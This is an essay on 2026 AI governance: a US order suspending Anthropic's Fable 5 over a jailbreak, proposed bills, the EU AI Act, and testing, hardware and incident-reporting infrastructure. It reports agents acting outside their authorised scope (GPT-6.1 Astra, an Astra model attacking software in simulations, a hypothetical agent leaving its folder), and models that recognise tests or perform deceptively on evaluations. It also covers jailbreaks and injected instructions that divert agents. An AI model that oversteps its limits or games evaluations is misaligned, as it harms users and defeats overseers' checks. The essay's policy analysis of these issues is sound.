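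The letter gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

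Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could release almost nothing, because nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, and an official might still have worried that someone would extend the technique. But if other models already on sale could do the same things, removing Fable 5 did not protect anyone from this technique.

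On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in his letter he cited appropriate safeguards and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The letter gave no further detail, so other developers could not tell from it what to offer. The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

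By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. In the company's tests it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

### GPT-5.6

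OpenAI had planned to open its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to all its customers on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead announced a limited preview for "a small group of trusted partners". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent names to the government, the government gave feedback, and the first users were customers the government had approved.

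OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but did not want it to become the "long-term default". The company judged that Sol had not reached the critical level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

### Licensing in practice

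Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Ball, whose proposal for private governance would have the state authorise verifiers, wrote that the country now had an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the argument most fully. It says the administration was now deciding what standards a model must meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it, without explicit authority from Congress.

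The two cases differ in law. Export rules barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access without a licence. OpenAI could lawfully have refused the government's request, but it received that request two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a competitor. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, largely conceded the critics' point. He told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. S&P Global (2026) reports that he was answering a question about how the government could compel the next company to come forward.

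Kessler also defended the letter. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call". He testified that the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the part of the Commerce Department that makes such assessments. The bureau had not consulted the State, Defense and Energy departments as it does for ordinary licences, because the rules for this kind of letter do not require it.

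Anthropic has said that CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be the best available and still fall short of what an official wants. To judge between them, an outsider would need to see the assessment and the standard used.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects to secrecy combined with unchecked power. An administration could, for example, secretly name one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's. The group also notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. None of this proves that officials acted for political reasons, but a published test would have made the suspicion much easier to check.

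Such a test might look like the scale for grading jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a technique on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily other people could find it. Based on Anthropic's tests, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first of these. A regulator could adopt a scale like this, but the regulator itself should decide what score justifies a recall, because the companies drafting the scale would be subject to it.

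### The legal basis of the export letter

The Commerce Department cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will use them. Mayer Brown calls the application to AI novel. The second power is tied to named countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

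It is also unclear whether a foreigner who types a question into Fable 5 has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user sees only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export, and a bill to change this was pending in Congress. The department could argue that users can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay finds this argument weak because the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though someone could, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

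No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, reports that the company dropped the case after access returned. The Commerce Department could therefore send another similar letter, and the company that received it could make the same arguments but would have no precedent to rely on.

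### The framework due by 1 August

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not disclose its contents. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official explained that the government would not share something with everyone just because it was unclassified.

Outsiders' knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. During the 30-day review a developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single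 office in charge.

The limit on employees is a real burden on developers, who use their newest models to build the next ones. With this limit, a review of public release would also restrict a model's use inside the company, which a licence to release does not affect.

Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry did not know which models it covered. Even those who attended were working largely from memory, because the White House did not let them scan or photograph the final document. In September a participant told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". People involved said they still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

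A framework like this can give officials an early look at a dangerous model, but customers can't learn much from it because nobody outside the review knows what a model had to do to pass.

### Three proposals for Congress

The 2026 bills would put a power to stop models into law. They differ mainly in whether officials would act first and defend the decision later, ask a court first, or examine every covered model before release.

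The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The section-by-section summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes two stages. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and that order would expire after 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding.

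Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing inside the department, where the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order. The developer could then take the case to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and on to the appeals court there. Congress would receive a copy of every order. A company that disobeyed an order could owe up to $10 million a day for each violation, and disobeying wilfully would be a crime.

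Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order against Heron's developer on 1 March and a final order as soon as that expires. The restrictions could last 135 days, until 14 July, before the Secretary had to make a new finding. Newer models may overtake a frontier model within about a year, so even a temporary order could take up much of a product's commercial life. That makes the early hearing valuable, although the order could take effect before anyone outside the department had examined the evidence.

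The Secretary could not suspend a model for ordinary unreliability, because the risk must meet the Act's definition of catastrophic and be imminent. A developer would have to report some lesser events, including a loss of control over a model. But if Heron went outside its folder in one task out of ten, the Secretary could not suspend it without evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

The Act would also be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have prevented the letter to Anthropic, because the Commerce Department cited a different ground, the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. A future Secretary who could not show an imminent catastrophe might therefore use export controls again.

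Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would close more of that gap. Business Today, relaying Politico, reports that it would bar every other federal agency from independently halting a model's development, release or internal use. Even the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the same Washington court to order a suspension.

The grounds are close to the FRONTIER Act's, with the same figures for casualties and damage and the same requirement that the danger be imminent. The government would ordinarily have to prove its case, because it is the party asking for the order. Unreliable behaviour alone would again not be sufficient grounds.

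Anthropic drafted this proposal after the government had forced two of its models offline, so it is unsurprising that it wants a judge to approve such orders first. Federal judges can already issue temporary restraining orders within hours when the harm is urgent, and they handle classified evidence in other national security cases, so speed is a less serious problem than proof. A judge would want evidence that the danger is imminent, but the evidence about catastrophic AI risk consists largely of contested estimates. An official who is unsure would find it easier to issue a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act than to persuade a court beforehand.

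The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make review compulsory. Before first releasing a covered model, and again before deploying a substantially modified version, developers would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk, developers could generally release the model only if they carried out the agency's recommendations.

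MeriTalk's account mentions no burden of proof. In practice the developer would have to act first, because it could not release a model before submitting it. The government would then have to act in time, because the developer could go ahead if the agency didn't finish the required review by the deadline. Under a similar rule in the 1938 US drug law, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the FDA's approval before sale.

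An agency with too few specialists could let a dangerous model through by missing its review deadline, or block a safe one indefinitely if there is no deadline. Of the three bills, this one requires the government to show the least, because the NSA could make a recommendation without first finding that a catastrophe is imminent. It still concerns what a model can do for an attacker, so the NSA might ask for better safeguards against jailbreaks but would have no evident reason to count how often Heron goes outside its folder.

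### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts. It can also ask a provider to correct a breach, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

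No European official has to approve a general-purpose model before release. The Commission supervises models once they are on the market. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to it, and the scientific panel can also alert it to problems.

The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The burden is therefore on the Commission at first, though it doesn't have to prove that a disaster is coming. It must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply before imposing a fine, and the provider can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

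These grounds are broader than the American ones. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public safety or fundamental rights, as well as significant effects on the EU market that result from a model's reach. It sets no minimum number of deaths. The Commission would have little reason to act if only Heron left its folder too often, but it could plausibly treat the same behaviour as a systemic risk if the model ran thousands of office agents and firms across Europe were losing records. The Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled any model so far, so nobody knows how much evidence it will require.

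| Power | Who decides | Who has to make the case | Would unreliable behaviour short of catastrophe suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter of June 2026 | The Commerce Department | The company, by applying for a licence or suing | No published criteria; the stated ground was foreign military intelligence |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, then a hearing and the courts | The Secretary | No |
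| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge | In the ordinary course, the government | No |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, before release | The developer must submit the model; the government must finish on time | No, unless it bears on cyberattacks or weapons |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, with court review of fines | The Commission | Possibly, if the effects are wide enough |

### Prior restraint

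In the United States, any such power may also have to satisfy the First Amendment. Courts there are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are official orders or licence requirements that block speech in advance. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, claiming a danger to national security. The Supreme Court held that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

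The closest precedent for AI also involves export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government required him to get an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licence rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion so that it could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The opinion is therefore not binding, but a lawyer for an AI company would cite it.

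The comparison is imperfect because Bernstein wanted other people to read his code, whereas customers of Fable 5 never see the model's weights. This undermines both the government's claim that access is an export and a developer's claim that giving access publishes the model. The developer would do better to rely on the model's answers and on customers' right to receive them. Legion argued something similar when it described Fable 5 and its answers as informational materials. Whether those answers are protected speech remains unsettled. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

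Defenders of government review can reply that they want to control what a model can do, whatever opinions it expresses. In 2002 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to require permits for large events in its parks, without the strict safeguards that apply to censors, because the city did not consider what the speakers would say. A rule against models that can break into computer networks resembles that permit requirement in some ways. The reply is weaker for a rule against models that can help make biological weapons. A model helps with those mainly by giving people information, so a judge might well see the rule as aimed at content.

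If the strict safeguards do apply, the main model is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected, and allowed only a brief ban before the ruling. Anthropic's draft fits this closely because it requires the government to go to a judge first. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the Secretary but leaves the developer to seek review, and 45 days might not count as brief. The American AI Security Act has a firm deadline, but its reported terms don't require the NSA to go to court.

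An emergency can justify a shorter procedure, at least where property is at stake. In 1908 the Supreme Court accepted that Chicago could seize food it believed was rotten, as long as the owner could contest the seizure afterwards. Similar reasoning supports a provisional order against a model that is about to cause a disaster. Officials would find it much harder to defend such an order against a risk that had stayed the same for months.

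*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that approval regulation can protect developers well enough, but its argument depends on published criteria and a route to court. The export letter and the August framework have neither. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could demand changes to the content of a model's outputs as a condition of release. If the standard were secret, a judge would struggle to tell whether officials held back a model because it could attack a power grid or because they disliked the political slant of its outputs.

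### When the developer stops itself

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That scope is the same kind of limit as Heron's folder.

None of the American powers would clearly have allowed an official to stop GPT-6.1 Astra for that reason alone. Someone would first have had to connect the breaches to an imminent catastrophe, or at least to cyberattacks or weapons. That connection is plausible, since AISI had found an earlier Astra model attacking software outside its permitted scope in simulations. But OpenAI didn't have to make it, because a company can act on a worrying test result that wouldn't persuade a judge, and can do so before any customer has the model.

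A developer can also change its mind just as easily. It might, under pressure from a competitor, accept a breach rate in December that it had rejected in September, and customers could not hold it to the earlier decision.

The FRONTIER Act could give such decisions more force through its fines for breaking a published safety framework, but not through its emergency orders. If OpenAI's framework promised not to release any model that exceeded its authorised scope in more than one task in 1,000, releasing a model that exceeded that rate might be an offence even if no catastrophe was imminent. But the bill only requires frameworks to cover catastrophic risk, so the company would have to make this promise voluntarily, knowing that it could be fined for breaking it.

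## What shared safety infrastructure would certification need?

Suppose OpenAI promised to release no model that exceeds its authorised scope in more than one task in 1,000. To hold the company to this, outsiders would need an agreed definition of a breach, tests that OpenAI hadn't used in training, and access to the model. If OpenAI wrote the definition and ran the tests itself, customers couldn't compare its figure with a competitor's, and nobody outside the company could check it.

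In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a US federal law that would require tests for severe risks, public reports, yearly outside audits and, for the most capable models, a government evaluation before release. Khan (2026) reviewed it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. She found that these requirements depend on measurement methods, risk thresholds and qualified assessors that mostly don't exist yet. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on testing and whistleblowers rely on the term. For loss of control and recursive self-improvement, researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the risk.

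Khan worries most that Congress could override state laws quickly, while the tests and assessors would take years. California's SB 53, a transparency law already in force, might then lapse before a federal system was working. Her criticism is a little unfair about testing, because OpenAI recommends making evaluations compulsory only once the government has enough expertise. It is fairer about state laws, because OpenAI would override them once the federal framework is "in place", which could be true legally long before anyone can run the required tests.

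A certificate for Heron would draw on six kinds of shared infrastructure:

| Component | What it does | Who runs it now | What it supports in a claim about Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public testing institutes | Test models independently, often before release | The US centre and the UK's AISI, among others | The breach rate in tests |
| Shared software and tests | Let different testers repeat the same test | AISI, universities and industry groups | Comparison with other agents and versions |
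| Technical standards | Fix definitions and methods | International, European and national standards bodies | What counts as a breach and as a pass |
| Secure access | Lets outsiders test a model without being able to steal it | Mostly the developers, by agreement | That the tested version is the one on sale |
| Incident reporting | Collects failures after release | State and EU authorities, and volunteers | The breach rate in real use |
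| Exchange between developers | Spreads news of newly found failures | An industry forum and one-off agreements | That testers looked for the known ways to fail |

### Public testing institutes

The main American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Its staff test models, often before release, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. Companies take part voluntarily, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI among those CAISI works with.

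NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* shows what a public institute can add. CAISI, a centre within NIST, tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and other agencies. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those running on leading US models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task. Heron's customers would want a test like that, since a document in the Reports folder could contain such an instruction.

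A ratio doesn't show how often a model fails, though, and a twelvefold increase might be tolerable from a base of 1 in 10,000 when it is not from a base of 1 in 100. The announcement also quoted the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates", so a foreign buyer might reasonably wonder how the department would have presented the opposite result.

In June 2026 the administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, the halt was to last while officials implemented that month's executive order. Accounts differ on whether the testing stopped too. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos. The Journal's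 sources said that internal evaluations continued, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people who said the same. The claim that testing continued has somewhat better support, because Ball was relaying other reports.

*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the centre was still not publishing on 8 November, three months after officials had finished the framework the order called for. It had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent director. The White House had removed one director in April after four days in the job, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director. Two former officials told Associated Press that the White House now wanted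 the centre to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more influence and money.

CAISI needs more money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts its funding for fiscal 2026 at $10 million, the same as in the previous two years. Transformer counts about $15 million because the centre also has a $10 million government loan to spend over two years. A developer that only just meets the FRONTIER Act's spending test for very large companies spends $10 million on AI in little more than a day. The House science committee has approved a bill that would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year. Representative Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. Khan expects that even then it would struggle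 with the cost of specialists and classified computing, rather than the cost of running tests on a finished model, which is fairly low.

Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model if an understaffed centre missed its deadline. Khan suggests giving a late evaluator a limited extension instead.

The UK's AISI is much larger than the US centre. Associated Press puts the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Transformer's ratio is lower because it includes the loan, and both figures imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but it works with other agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre and has an agreement with the US centre to share research and testing. OpenAI's published account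 of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the US centre found. This is weak evidence about the quality of the US centre's work, because officials may have kept its findings secret.

Customers can't rely on a certificate that rests on secret findings, and such secrecy predates the order of June 2026. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an exercise NIST ran in October 2024, in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways round the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST never published the report. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies was also very difficult under President Biden. A law could require the institute to publish its results by a fixed date and confine dangerous details to a classified annex.

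### Shared software and common tests

If two laboratories test Heron with different software, their results may differ because, for example, one gives the agent more time or lets it retry after an error. AISI addresses this problem with Inspect, a free, open-source program for running evaluations. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for running the model and a rule for scoring it, and Inspect keeps a detailed log. For Heron, the tasks would be folders to tidy, and the scoring rule would flag file operations elsewhere on the computer. Another laboratory could then run the same evaluation and check the result.

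The log is especially important for agents because a tester has to check the whole course of a task. The Associated Press reports that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even in simple cases such as booking a flight.

Common test suites could also spare developers and governments from repeating work. In 2025 the US centre's predecessor chose Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, as its first outside evaluator. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* says that a developer could test a model once and share the results with institutes in several countries. This would work for a basic model that every country receives in the same form, but a customer who connects Heron to an email account would still need new tests. An evaluator's independence can also change quickly. Later in 2025 Meta, which develops frontier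 models, bought almost half of Scale.

Using the same tests everywhere also creates a risk that every laboratory will miss the same failure. Suppose each of two laboratories has a 20% chance of overlooking a particular kind of failure. The chance that both overlook it is 4% if they design their tests independently, but 20% if they use the same suite, in which case the second laboratory's approval adds very little. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring each laboratory to run the common suite for comparison and then tests of its own design. Results from the laboratories' own tests would be harder to compare, so a certificate should report them separately from the common results.

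### Standards for definitions and methods

Even identical tests can produce conflicting verdicts if testers count breaches differently. Suppose two laboratories each run 5,000 Heron tasks and see the same 12 file operations outside the folder. Nine created temporary files that Heron removed a moment later. The first laboratory counts all 12 as breaches and reports 2.4 in 1,000. The second ignores the temporary files and reports 0.6 in 1,000. Heron's limit is 1 in 1,000, so whether it passes depends on how the laboratory defines a breach.

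Technical standards are meant to settle such questions. The international bodies ISO and IEC write them jointly, European standards bodies are preparing some to support the EU AI Act, and NIST issues guidance in the United States. Much of the existing work concerns organisations. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, covers how a company manages its AI systems but doesn't limit how often an agent may exceed its instructions. NIST's guidance on generative AI addresses model behaviour more directly, but participants in the 2024 exercise reportedly found some of its categories too vague to use. Khan adds that existing state laws, voluntary commitments and the EU code of practice don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so a federal law could not simply combine them.

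Developers have much of the expertise needed to write better standards, and a strong interest in the outcome. OpenAI wants the US centre to develop its methods with the companies it measures. Khan warns that a neutral law based on industry-written benchmarks would be "in effect, an industry regime". She would still let companies contribute, but the public body would publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text.

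Government purchasing could give a standard some force before any licensing law passes. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies refuse to use frontier systems that have not had a recognised evaluation. Khan considers this one of the more enforceable ideas in the blueprint, because the government already controls what it buys. But agencies cannot apply such a rule until someone produces an evaluation they can recognise.

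### Secure access for outside evaluators

Developers now mostly decide what outsiders may see, and METR has received quite different terms from Anthropic and OpenAI. The access a tester needs depends on the claim being tested. To count breaches, a tester can use Heron as a customer would. To learn how Heron behaves without a safeguard, the tester needs the developer to switch it off, as OpenAI did with its cyber filters for AISI's tests of Astra. If the tester suspects that Heron recognises tests, access to Heron's written reasoning or internal activity might help to confirm it.

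Testers also have secrets to protect, so Google's pilot hides an evaluator's prompts from the company. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how secure hardware could protect both sides. The test would run on the model inside the hardware, which would reveal only the final result, so the evaluator would never see the model's weights and the developer would never see the test. Researchers have built a prototype using the security features of existing chips.

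Secure hardware could also produce a signed record of which model was tested and which is now serving customers. This record would fill the gap Abraham and Bucknall found when they looked for evidence that companies were still running the versions described in their safety reports.

But a tester who receives only a score can't work out why Heron failed or whether it detected that it was being tested. Outsiders also can't judge whether the hidden tasks resemble real work. As a reasonable compromise, an independent reviewer could read the hidden tasks, and the institute could replace some of them each year and publish the old ones.

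### Licences that a chip could enforce

Petrie and colleagues would use similar hardware to enforce rules about how people use AI chips. A tamper-proof case would hold the chip and a second processor that controls everything passing in or out. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

One use of this hardware is an "operating licence". Suppose Heron's developer wants to train a new model with 3 × 10^26 operations:

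1. The developer passes an audit.
2. The authority issues a digital licence for a run of that size, with an expiry date and a signature that nobody else can forge.
3. The second processor in each device checks the signature and the date before it allows the run to start.
4. The processors keep a running total of the operations that have gone into the model, and block further training if the total exceeds the limit.
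5. When the licence expires, the developer must get a new one to continue.

The expiry date makes the licence enforceable. The chip's owner controls which messages reach it, so the owner could block an order to stop. But once the licence expires, the chip needs a new one to keep working.

The same approach could enforce other rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could block further training unless the developer runs certain evaluations at regular intervals, or could run a powerful model only with particular safeguards in place. A regulator could also keep the model's weights encrypted so that only approved devices could run it. This would make it much harder for a company to get approval for one model and quietly deploy another, one of the most serious problems in Salvador's scheme.

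None of this would establish that Heron behaves well. The chip could confirm that Heron passed a test, but the result would be only as meaningful as the test. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it is very hard to stop a developer from training a model to perform deceptively on an evaluation. They also doubt that anyone can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check them automatically.

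A chip also has little information about what happens outside it. If Heron sends an instruction to delete a spreadsheet, the chip can process the instruction without information about whether the user gave permission or which folder the file is in. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for weaknesses. The computation may be the same whether the user plans to fix or exploit them.

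The hardware isn't finished. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but thought that a highly secure one could take several years and that early versions might have to compromise on security. The hardware would also let the authority stop a company's chips by not renewing a licence. An official could use this power against a company they disliked, which is a serious concern after the unexplained restrictions of June 2026. The proposal includes some protection against this, such as a basic set of computations that a chip always permits, or a requirement that several governments sign each licence.

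### Incident records and failure rates

Since a chip can't detect what Heron does on customers' computers, evidence about real use has to come from the people who use it. SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and the EU has its own reporting requirement for the most powerful models. The publicly searchable AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports. The US government is still deciding its approach. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that a federal task force announced on 4 October has 120 days to study the risks of AI, and that its work should include existing ways of reporting incidents.

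The legal duties concern serious harm, so an agent that moves the wrong spreadsheet would rarely trigger them. Even serious incidents are hard to define. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report. She thinks an AI reporting system needs a clear threshold, a deadline, a named recipient and rules on confidentiality. Such a system would also have a gap for open models, because developers can't monitor models that other people run on their own computers.

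Suppose 40 companies use version 4 of Heron and agree to pool their records. Over three months they give it 2 million tasks and report 1,400 breaches of the folder limit. To compare Heron with a competing agent, Magpie, they need to count tasks as well as breaches. Magpie has 200 reported breaches, but if it carried out 100,000 tasks, its reported rate is 2 in 1,000, compared with 0.7 in 1,000 for Heron.

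Many public databases can't be used to calculate incident rates because they record incidents but not the number of uses. A rise in reports might mean that a system has become worse, more people are using it, or journalists are more interested in it. Aviation authorities avoid part of this problem by publishing the number of accidents per 100,000 flight hours.

Heron's 0.7 in 1,000 is still too low if customers overlook some breaches. If k is the number of reported breaches, n the number of tasks, and d the share of all breaches that customers report, then

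breach rate = k / (n × d)

To estimate d, an inspector could choose 20,000 of the 2 million tasks at random and read their complete file logs. Suppose the inspector finds 20 breaches, of which customers had reported 14. The estimate of d is then 70%, and the corrected rate is

1,400 / (2,000,000 × 0.7) = 1 in 1,000

That is exactly Heron's limit. But 20 breaches are a small sample, so d could plausibly be from about 48% to 86%, which puts the breach rate between about 0.8 and 1.5 in 1,000. Even with 2 million tasks, the inspector can't tell whether Heron meets its limit. Pooling another million would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty is in d, and the inspector would need to read more logs to reduce it.

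An average can also hide a local problem. Suppose one company accounts for 900 of the 1,400 reports but only 100,000 of the tasks. Its rate is 9 reports per 1,000 tasks, compared with about 0.26 for the other 39 companies. Perhaps that company changed Heron's prompt or gave it an extra tool. The record therefore needs to include the version and set-up for each group of tasks. It doesn't need to include the customers' documents, so companies should be more willing to contribute.

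Such a record has a major advantage over laboratory tests, because the tasks are real and Heron is less likely to treat them as a test. But it becomes available only after release, and it is useful mainly for survivable failures that happen often enough to count.

Companies may also hide incidents if a report could lead to a fine or a lawsuit. Aviation partly addresses this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect confidential reports from pilots and others and remove their names before sharing the lessons. An AI version could protect people who promptly report honest mistakes, while leaving developers liable for any harm.

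### What developers could tell each other

If Heron's developer discovers that a hidden instruction in a spreadsheet makes the agent leave its folder, other developers should test for the same weakness. Otherwise their agents may be certified without being tested for it.

AI developers already share some safety information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that the companies in the White House accord are to meet regularly about standards and best practices. All of this is voluntary, so a developer can withhold its most embarrassing findings.

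If details of a weakness leaked, they could also help attackers. Security researchers have long dealt with this by telling the affected company first and publishing after it has had time to fix the problem. That is harder with jailbreaks, which may work on many companies' models and have no complete fix. A public institute could circulate a general warning and give the exact technique only to developers whose models are vulnerable.

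Competition law also limits what developers can share. OpenAI asks for legal certainty that they may share threat intelligence, test methods, lessons from incidents and best practices. Khan describes this as a request for protection from antitrust law. She finds good precedent for part of it, since existing cybersecurity protections let companies exchange narrow, factual information about attacks. Those protections provide much less support for sharing test methods and best practices. Competitors who meet to discuss those could also agree, for their own benefit, on when to release models or how demanding a safety threshold should be.

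Congress could protect the exchange of specific facts, such as a description of a failure and the versions it affects, but not prices, release dates or product plans. Developers could send anything more sensitive to a public institute, which would turn it into a test and give every developer the result, including those outside the industry forum. To do this, the US centre would need more staff and permission to publish again.

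## Would licensing entrench the largest developers or push development elsewhere?

Better tests and standards would make a licence more informative, but they wouldn't address the most common public objections to licensing. Critics say that licensing would protect the companies that already lead, give officials too much power over who succeeds, and fail to stop determined developers.

### Whether anyone could enforce it

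Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing would be hard to enforce. Malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so the government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs, which gets harder as training gets cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, cost less than $1 million to train. They concluded that licensing only the most powerful models would "at most, buy a few years of time".

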